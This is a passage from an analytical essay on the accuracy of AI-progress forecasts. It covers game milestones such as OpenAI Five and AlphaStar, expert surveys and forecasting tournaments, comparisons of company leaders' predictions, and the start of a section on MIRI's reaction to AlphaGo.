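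OpenAI also underestimated its program in smaller ways. It arranged practice games against an amateur team and a semi-professional team "expecting to lose soundly", but the program won two of its first three games against each. The program also played well alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI had considered a match with mixed teams for the 2018 tournament but dropped the idea because it assumed the program would need special training.

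OpenAI was too optimistic about adding heroes. Going from 5 heroes to 18 had barely slowed the training, and OpenAI expected the same to hold for larger numbers. It spent several weeks training with a pool of up to 25. With the new heroes, the program reached the level of the top 5% of players but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the April 2019 match, and OpenAI did not know why.

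OpenAI's summary, that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale", also leaves out much of the help the program had. Hand-written code controlled which items the heroes bought and the order in which they learned their abilities. The program earned rewards for gold and kills as well as for winning. When OpenAI rewarded an earlier one-against-one version only for winning, training took about ten times as long and levelled off at a lower standard. Adding computers was not enough by itself either. In small experiments, training on game data that was a few minutes old slowed learning considerably, and using each piece of data two or three times halved the speed of learning. OpenAI said that most of its research effort had gone into reaching and using such a scale.

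OpenAI aimed to beat top professionals at The International in August 2018. It wrote that it might not succeed but had "a real shot". Irpan put the chance at about 50%. He worried less about how fast the program learned than about the remaining programming, because OpenAI had to add several missing features of the game in two months and might have to restart training each time. The program lost, but one loss is little evidence for or against a 50% forecast, and OpenAI had given no probability.

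By April 2019 the program had received eight times as much training, equivalent to 45,000 years of play, and it won 99.9% of games against the version that had lost in August. It then beat OG, the world champions. OpenAI attributed the turnaround to the extra computation. OpenAI had avoided the restarts that worried Irpan by using techniques it called surgery to carry a trained network over to a new version of the game or a larger network. It did this more than twenty times in ten months.

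A single match could not show whether people would find a way to exploit the program, so from 18 to 21 April OpenAI let anyone play it. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, and 29 teams beat it. In 3,140 of the wins, the human team left before the end, sometimes before the game proper had started. Excluding those games, the program won 99.0%.

The program still played only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. There are about 5 million ways to draw two opposing teams of five from 17 heroes, and about 22 quadrillion ways to draw them from 117. OpenAI also removed the items that let a player control several units at once. The program read the state of the game directly as numbers, so it immediately had information that people have to click around to find. OpenAI retired it from competition that month, before it had played the full game against anyone.

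In a last experiment, between May and June 2019, OpenAI trained a new program from scratch with the final settings. It used a fifth of the computation of the version that had beaten OG, and won over 98% of its games against that version. Most of the original computation had gone into finding out what to do, so a forecast based on it would have overestimated how much a second success needed.

### AlphaStar

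DeepMind announced in November 2016 that it would work on StarCraft II. In the game, each player collects resources, builds a base, raises an army and tries to destroy the opponent. Each player controls one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, and professionals usually specialise in one.

David Churchill, a computer scientist in Newfoundland who ran a yearly competition for StarCraft programs and advised DeepMind on its tools, was probably the outsider best placed to forecast. In 2017, MIT Technology Review asked him when a program could trounce a professional such as Byun Hyun Woo, the 2016 world champion, and he said five to ten years. In WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017), published when DeepMind released its tools that August, he guessed it would take five years for a program to beat a human. Both times he warned that Go experts would have given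 a similar figure just before AlphaGo.

Other people mostly agreed that beating the top StarCraft players would take a while. Fortune (2017) wrote that it was likely years away. Byun, who was 24, did not expect to lose to a machine in his lifetime. Lee Jaedong, a retired professional, thought machines could win because they never tire and can move much faster than people. Churchill rated the programs of the day as low amateurs. In *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft*, Kim and Lee (2017) reported a 4–0 win for a human player in what they described as the first contest between AI systems and professionals.

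DeepMind's researchers were cautious too. Oriol Vinyals, who later co-led the project, told *WIRED* that the game would require DeepMind "to innovate in planning, memory, and how we deal with uncertainty." *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) lists two later statements by Vinyals. In March 2018 he said he didn't know whether the program would be able to beat the best players. On 3 November, when asked whether people could play it that day, he said, "For us, it's still a bit early in the research."

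Less than six weeks later, on 12 December, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional, 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a stronger professional, by the same score. Vinyals may have been keeping quiet about good results, as Hassabis had done in 2015. But he may also have meant what he said. The final stage of training took only 14 days, so the versions that won probably did not exist on 3 November.

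DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes two stages of training. In the first, a network learned to imitate recorded games between people, and imitation alone was enough to beat StarCraft's toughest built-in opponent 95% of the time. The second stage used self-play, but in StarCraft, as in rock-paper-scissors, every strategy loses to some other, so DeepMind set up a league. It kept copies of old versions as permanent opponents and regularly added new ones with their own goals, such as beating a particular rival or winning with a particular kind of unit. Each learned from up to 200 years of play. For the matches, DeepMind drew on the mixture of versions that was hardest for the rest of the league to exploit.

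Vinyals's expectation that StarCraft would require innovation held up better than OpenAI's did, since AlphaStar's league was a new training method. The lesson of AlphaGo Zero did not carry over to StarCraft, where DeepMind went back to using human games little more than a year after dispensing with them in Go.

DeepMind kept the ten wins secret until 24 January 2019, when it announced them in a live broadcast. MaNa then beat a newer version of AlphaStar in front of the audience. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) gave the professionals' total as one win in eleven games.

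People immediately argued about whether the matches were fair. AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map, and TLO normally plays Zerg. In the ten games it won, AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person sees one screen at a time and has to move the camera. The version that lost to MaNa had to use a camera, but it had also trained for only seven days, half as long as its predecessors, so one defeat doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

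The other dispute was over speed, which players measure in actions per minute. DeepMind gave averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

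Korzekwa studied those bursts in AlphaStar's five wins against MaNa and in 15 recorded games between professionals. MaNa reached 615 actions per minute in the second game, but this was early on, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders. During combat, human players mostly peaked between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa could not find a clear case above about 450. In each of its wins, AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more during its fastest five seconds of fighting, with perfect accuracy and no wasted actions. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought the question was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics believed. If he is right, Lee Jaedong was correct in 2017 when he predicted that a machine could win and that it would do so through speed.

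DeepMind responded with a version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera, had tighter limits on its speed and could play all three races. From July 2019 it played anonymously on the public European servers against people who had agreed that they might face it. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported at the end of October that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, or roughly the top 135. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents. The test was not perfectly blind, because after 50 games players noticed three accounts with identical numbers of games and some inhumanly difficult actions, and DeepMind then began switching accounts.

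DeepMind then said it had completed the StarCraft challenge. Churchill called the program very impressive but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level", and thought it was vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies.

### Irpan's predictions about AlphaStar

Irpan is one of the few people who published forecasts about AlphaStar and later checked them. *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) quotes three of these forecasts.

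In February 2019, soon after the broadcast, he predicted that AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional, with any race and on any map, within a year, assuming DeepMind changed nothing except the program's view of the whole map. He put the chance above 50% if DeepMind also limited the program's speed. In July, when DeepMind announced the anonymous games, he wrote that he expected AlphaStar "to beat everyone in blind games by this point".

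DeepMind did limit the speed, so the first forecast no longer applied. Irpan lowered the second from perhaps 55% to 45%, with three months left and assuming DeepMind was still working on the program. He judged the July prediction "rather decidedly wrong", and thought he had misread DeepMind's behaviour. The company had previously announced things only when it was very confident of them, so he took the public test as a sign that it had already succeeded. He now suspected that DeepMind had disclosed the test partly for legal reasons, and had been confident only that a test was worth running.

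Before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage had drawn the same kind of inference from Hassabis's confidence and had been right. A company's announcements are evidence about its unpublished results, but the strength of that evidence depends on the company's reasons for making them, which outsiders usually have to guess.

### The unmet milestone

In *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) asked Metaculus users to predict when an AI would pass this stricter test. The question opened on 17 November 2019 and drew 154 forecasters. It closed on 30 November 2023 without a qualifying win, and Metaculus recorded the answer as later than that date.

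The most likely explanation is that DeepMind, the strongest contender, had stopped pursuing the challenge. It had declared the challenge complete less than three weeks before the question opened, although AlphaStar had not yet beaten the best players. Getting from the top 0.15% to the top ten would have taken more training, perhaps new methods, and someone to organise a match. No other group seems to have taken over the project, and as of December 2026 there is no sign of a later formal win over a top-ten player.

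That is weak evidence about what AI could do if a well-funded team tried. Few people were working on Go before 2014 either, and the slow progress misled forecasters about what would happen once a large company took an interest. Forecasters made the opposite mistake with StarCraft, where they expected a large company's rapid progress to continue, but the company stopped working on the game.

### Mistaken methods and early verdicts

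The builders' clearest errors were about methods. Hassabis thought learning without human games would be slower and bring no gain in strength, and OpenAI thought long games would need a new type of algorithm. Both expected too little from a fairly simple approach that used a lot of computation. But OpenAI expected too much when it added heroes, and DeepMind did need the league for AlphaStar. These examples also suffer from selection bias. OpenAI wrote about its surprise because the simple method worked, and a team that expected a simple method to work and saw it fail would have had less to announce.

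Working on the system did not prevent these mistakes, but it let the builders discover them early. OpenAI was the first to have evidence that PPO could handle long games. It soon lost this advantage because it published the finding during the project, and Irpan read about it and revised his views within days.

Outside observers erred differently, by treating a milestone as reached when a program had met an easier version of it. On the day of the broadcast, *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* (Stokel-Walker, 2019) reported that AI was "now" better than people at the game. In October, an AI researcher at Oregon State University described the program as essentially superhuman, although it had just lost 29 of 90 games to strong players. A year later, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) described the 2018 program as playing only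 at a "broadly high professional level", yet the table on the same page dates superhuman play to 2018.

Forecasts of the next step were also too early. In early 2019, Korzekwa asked friends and colleagues about AlphaStar. On average, they thought it had come less than a year sooner than expected. Most predicted that within two years a program would beat the best humans without any of the disputed advantages, but there was no known demonstration of such a program by early 2021.

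Forecasters mostly didn't face this problem with Go. AlphaGo played the ordinary game, on the ordinary board, and a player gains no advantage by placing a stone quickly or precisely. In StarCraft, as Irpan pointed out, a player has to both find a good move and carry it out, so a program can win with mediocre ideas and superb execution. Whether such a win counts as beating people at StarCraft depends on what the forecaster wanted to know.

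Churchill's guess of five years from August 2017 shows how much depends on the definition:

| Milestone | First met | Churchill's five-year guess |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a professional with one race, on one map, while seeing the whole map | December 2018 | More than 3½ years too late |
| Grandmaster rank with a camera and limits on speed | By October 2019 | Nearly 3 years too late |
| Beating a top-ten player in a formal match | No known case by December 2026 | At least 4 years too early |

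*WIRED* reported only that his guess was about when a program could "beat a human". His other estimate, five to ten years, was for beating players of world-champion class, and that range does not end until 2027. A 2016 survey of AI researchers defined the milestone differently, requiring a program that sees only the video on the screen, and AlphaStar never played that way.

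## Surveys and forecasting contests, and whether people closer to the work forecast better

Surveys and forecasting contests are better evidence than press quotations because the organisers ask many people the same questions before anyone knows the answers, so later writers cannot choose which forecasts are preserved.

In the best-known survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey began seven weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended, so the answers show what researchers expected next, not what the field had expected of AlphaGo.

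### Seven game forecasts from 2016

The survey by Grace and colleagues covered 32 narrow tasks, seven of which involved playing games. Each respondent saw a random selection of the tasks, so between 24 and 44 people answered each question about games. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year, whether or not it would choose to.

Some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within fixed periods, such as ten years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, where $F_i(t)$ is the probability that the task is feasible within *t* years. They then averaged the curves of all *n* people:

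$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

The median forecast is the *t* at which $F(t)$ reaches one half.

Two reviews from 2023 checked the 2016 survey's forecasts against results. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, a blog post by a researcher at Rethink Priorities, covers results up to February, and *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander (2023), covers them up to June. The strict scores below mostly follow these reviews, while the lenient scores also count near equivalents.

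| Task | What it required | Median forecast | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best humans | 3 years (mid-2019) | Unmet in June 2023 | The same |
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (early 2020) | Met in 2019 | Met in 2019 |
| StarCraft II | Beat the best players at least half the time, seeing only a video of the screen | 6 years (mid-2022) | No known case by December 2026 | Met in 2019, nearly 3 years before the forecast date |
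| Half of Atari games | Beat human novices after 20 minutes of practice | 6.6 years (early 2023) | Unmet in June 2023 | The same |
| All Atari games | Beat professional game testers without game-specific knowledge | 8.8 years (spring 2025) | Unmet in June 2023 | Met in 2020, 5 years before the forecast date |
| A random computer game | Play like a human novice after under 10 minutes | 12.4 years (late 2028) | Unmet in June 2023, not yet due | Arguably met in November 2026, 2 years before the forecast date |
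| Go with human practice | Beat the best players after only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years (early 2034) | Unmet in June 2023, not yet due | The same |

The poker forecast was very good. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at Texas hold 'em, including a former World Series champion, and all three of Alexander's judges accepted this. Pluribus played separate hands rather than a knockout tournament, but the task required only that a program play well enough to win a tournament.

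Researchers were too optimistic about Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult. Respondents who named years gave a 90% chance that a program would beat the best humans within six years. The Rethink Priorities researcher thought the forecast failed mainly because no large laboratory had seriously tried. He guessed that if the top laboratories had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four unmet tasks by the time he wrote: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, folding laundry, and Go with human practice. The respondents were forecasting what a laboratory could do if it wanted to, but a strict scorer counts only what somebody has demonstrated.

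The StarCraft and Atari forecasts were both too pessimistic if scored leniently, but the StarCraft forecast was too optimistic if scored strictly. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank in 2019 but never beat the best players from video alone. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 outscored the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari test set. Both 2023 reviews still counted the Atari task as unmet, and a strict scorer can object that the test set leaves out most of the several hundred Atari games.

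The Go question was about a system that could learn from far fewer games than AlphaGo had. Grace and colleagues told respondents that Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million. AlphaGo Zero later needed only about 2.4 million games, half of its 4.9-million-game training run, to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. That was still nearly 50 times Lee's estimated total.

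The Go forecast also shows how much the form of a question matters. The combined median was 17.6 years, which puts the milestone in 2034, but the median among answers that named a year for a 50% chance was 8.5 years, or around the start of 2025. Similarly, the median respondent who named a year thought AI had a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 song within ten years, but people who gave a probability for the same ten years put it at only 27.5%. Researchers with settled views would not have given such different answers.

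### ARC-AGI-3

The question about random computer games has a close modern counterpart in ARC-AGI-3. This is a set of game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. At the launch in March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

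If this counts as learning an unfamiliar game, it came two years before the date researchers gave in 2016. But the 2016 question covered any computer game, including difficult ones, and allowed less than ten minutes of play. ARC-AGI-3 uses environments that its designers built for the test. A good score is evidence that a program could learn many unfamiliar games quickly, but it doesn't show that the program could learn a commercial strategy game as quickly.

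The two scores would also make a forecast hard to judge. Someone who predicted in March 2026 that a model would reach 100% by the end of the year was right on the adapted setup but, as of November, not yet right on the standard one. No one could have forecast much from the March scores alone, because a score under 1% shows that a model is below the range the test can measure, but not how far below.

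### How good the 2016 survey was overall

*Scoring forecasts* covers all 32 tasks. It uses the Brier score, which compares each probability $p_i$ with the outcome $o_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and by the post's count, ten were. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long.

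These figures suggest well-judged optimism, but they are weaker evidence of the researchers' knowledge than they appear. Ten tasks out of 32 is 31%, and a forecaster who gave every task that chance, without distinguishing poker from writing a bestseller, would have scored $0.31 \times 0.69 \approx 0.21$, the same as the researchers. That forecaster would have needed to know the overall pace of progress, which is itself difficult. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since randomly shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31.

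The same method gives a score of 0.11 for the seven game tasks on the strict outcomes, and 0.23 if StarCraft and Atari count as reached. The whole difference comes from Atari. The post rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability for which respondents gave a date, which is 10% for Atari. With only seven tasks, one disputed result can change the score from good to mediocre.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that, across the 32 tasks, AI progressed more slowly than researchers expected in games and robotics and faster in writing and programming. The largest error was in mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast was that AI would take 43 years, until about 2059, to routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so the forecast now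 looks about three decades too late.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and about 740 researchers answered. Alexander calls the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts "mind-boggling" but thinks the second round casts doubt on it. The 2022 respondents expected a program to play poker at World Series level in 2027, although Pluribus had already done so in 2019. The judges decided that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, could do five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

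By June 2023, AI had achieved nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. No task could yet have come later than expected, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks at most should have come that early.

Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, and would give the same number whenever they were asked. The game forecasts fit this well. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the expected date moved later by one year for beating professionals at all Atari games, four for Angry Birds, five for StarCraft, six for both the random game and the 20-minute Atari task, seven and a half for Go with a human amount of practice, and eight for poker. The median shift for these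 games was six years, the same as the time between the surveys. Across all 32 tasks, the median shift was three years.

### Whether standing in the field matters

Almost all these respondents worked in machine learning, but most did not study poker or StarCraft. That may be why so many missed Pluribus, even though it had been in the news. Testing whether people closer to the work forecast better requires comparing them with people further from it.

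In an early study, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. They also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. That result became well known, but Grace later traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even a correct comparison could only have shown whether the two groups' predictions differed, not which group was more accurate, because nobody had built human-level AI.

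The 2016 survey has the same limit. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and tested whether the answers varied with a researcher's seniority or citations. They fitted a regression to the logarithm of each person's median forecast:

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Citations (logarithm, standardised) | −0.10 | 0.13 |
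| Years since starting a PhD (standardised) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| First degree in North America rather than Asia | 1.05 | 0.21 |

A coefficient of 1.05 on a logarithmic scale multiplies the forecast by $e^{1.05}$, or almost three. The combined forecast was 30 years for people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The coefficients for citations and seniority correspond to differences of about 10%, and both are smaller than their standard errors.

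If technical knowledge determines people's forecasts, it is hard to see why the location of their first university should triple the time they expect. But we can learn little from the regression about whether people closer to the work forecast better. Everyone in it had recently published at one of two specialist conferences, and 82% worked in academia, so it mostly compares well-known machine-learning researchers with less well-known ones, rather than people who were building the most capable systems with people who were reading about them.

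### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct test. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who often have no special knowledge of the subject. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Four of these were about AI. Three used benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to each actual outcome.

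| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less wrong on every question. When the probabilities in each column are multiplied, the four results together are 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence that the experts forecast better if the questions were independent, but the same few language models raised the scores on all of them. If the four results are counted as one surprise, the ratio is closer to three.

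Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant.

The climate questions suggest another explanation for the experts' success with AI. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts also forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less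 accurate about green technology, where it was slow. People may choose a field partly because they believe in its prospects, in which case their optimism will be mistaken for knowledge whenever the field does well.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the rule. On these questions, combining forecasts and extending the trend helped more than being a specialist.

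### The panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces its panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. The institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. The experts expected much less from AI than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

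In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of only 15 problems. Other models had already solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one. A score from 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds, though GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

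By spring 2026 the experts no longer expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May the panel forecast how AI would do on a measure from the research group METR, which rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the medians were:

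| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First success on tasks of 8 hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was roughly what all three groups had forecast for December.

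The superforecasters had also changed their minds more. In summer 2025, when the panel first rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, superforecasters gave it 7.50 and experts 7.86. Nine months later, the superforecasters had raised their rating by 0.39 and the experts by 0.20, which brought the two groups to almost the same figure. The superforecasters had started out less accurate than the experts on near-term progress, but they seem to have caught up by watching public results, without any special position in the field. If their date for eight-hour tasks proves more accurate than the experts', they will have overtaken them.

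*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that one of the panel's widely quoted results was wrongly published as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe what had happened. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 20%, expecting a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

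### A contest among people who followed the field

The website AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts for 2025, which drew 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. About 73% said that they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Few can have known the companies' unpublished results, so the survey is a reasonable test of how far one can get by following public research closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

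| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

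The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. Most were for large rises in scores within one year, far larger than a cautious outsider would have predicted.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 25%, while people were still submitting forecasts. The median before that news was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high. The combined forecast came within a point of the result. The change also shows how much a single announcement improved the forecasts of people who had no access to the model.

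The forecasters did worst on revenue. Their starting figure for OpenAI was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would only have raised typical forecasts to about $19 billion. Forecasters could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-Bench and 58% for revenue.

Within this group, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks very slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. Optimism about AI gave no advantage even in a year of fast progress, perhaps because everyone in the group was already following the trends.

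### Company leaders

Todd, a writer who joined the expert panel in August 2025, compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress to October 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader said something would happen in six months, Todd suggests, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

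Some of the errors were large. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem like the famous ones on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Less than two years later, AI was solving many important open problems.

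Todd attributes part of the error to how people read benchmark scores. A score may rise by the same factor each year rather than by the same number of points. Going from 2% to 4% is then as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and people who expect another two points will forecast far too low.

Of the groups in Todd's ranking, company leaders are closest to the work and the public is furthest from it. The leaders did best in Todd's account, which appears to support the idea that being closer to the work helps people forecast, but there are at least four other reasons why they might have done well.

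How accurate leaders appear depends partly on which statements are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of high-profile public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses included forecasts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish an error rate, and "join the workforce" can be interpreted in many ways. Still, on a list like this one, leaders look considerably more than slightly too optimistic.

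Company leaders also control some of what they forecast. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often leads its model announcements with its SWE-Bench score, and that some people's job is to raise such scores. A chief executive who forecasts the score is partly announcing a plan. The plan helps outsiders predict when a milestone will be reached, but it doesn't show that the executive understands AI better than an outsider who has read the same plan. Plans can also change, as DeepMind's did when it stopped work on StarCraft.

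Leaders also have reasons to sound optimistic about progress, because the promise of rapid progress helps them attract investors, customers and staff. A leader who would have made the same prediction regardless of the laboratory's results was not passing on knowledge, even if the prediction came true.

Finally, any consistent optimist looks good in a period of fast progress, even without knowing more than other forecasters. In the 2016 survey, a more optimistic forecaster would have done worse than the median researcher, with a Brier score of 0.29 against 0.21 (lower is better). In the 2022 survey, which asked the same questions, the more optimistic forecaster would have done better.

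The timing of Todd's comparison also favours the optimists. By October 2026, an end-of-year forecast could already have proved too slow, if AI had passed the predicted level, but it could not yet have proved too fast. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high, but nobody could count it as an error in October. The leaders' six-month predictions had come due and could fail in either direction, so they provide a more complete record.

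A better test would follow the same people through slow and fast periods of progress. It would also check whether insiders can predict which tasks AI will manage first, since general optimism can't help with the order. In the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which ordinary researchers expected AI to manage tasks and the actual order. They again expected Angry Birds to come first.

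Daniel Kokotajlo began to expect general AI sooner around the time he joined OpenAI. In a Metaculus comment quoted by Alexander, he said the new job was one cause, but "mostly it wasn't the stuff I learned on the job." He had also built models and thought the question through again. Kokotajlo later led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described. But its revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in yearly revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

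## The argument that safety researchers must be close to the work to see what is coming

AlphaGo surprised some safety researchers too, and their accounts are the most direct evidence on whether closer contact with capabilities research would have warned them. Most of these accounts concern the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI is a good case for testing whether distance from the work leaves safety researchers unprepared, because in 2015 it worked mainly on mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoning system should behave and did little with neural networks.

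### What MIRI made of AlphaGo

The earliest record is one line in MIRI's February 2016 newsletter, which listed the win over Fan Hui among its news links and called it "a major break from trend in Go progress" (MIRI, 2016). The research updates in the same issue covered topics far from Go, such as Dutch book arguments, which show that a person with inconsistent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. The newsletter doesn't mention what anyone at MIRI had expected of Go programs.

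People began to use AlphaGo as an argument against MIRI during the match with Lee Sedol. In the discussion *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, one reader thought that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks. They also asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach to "friendliness", then a common word for giving an AI system goals that are good for people.

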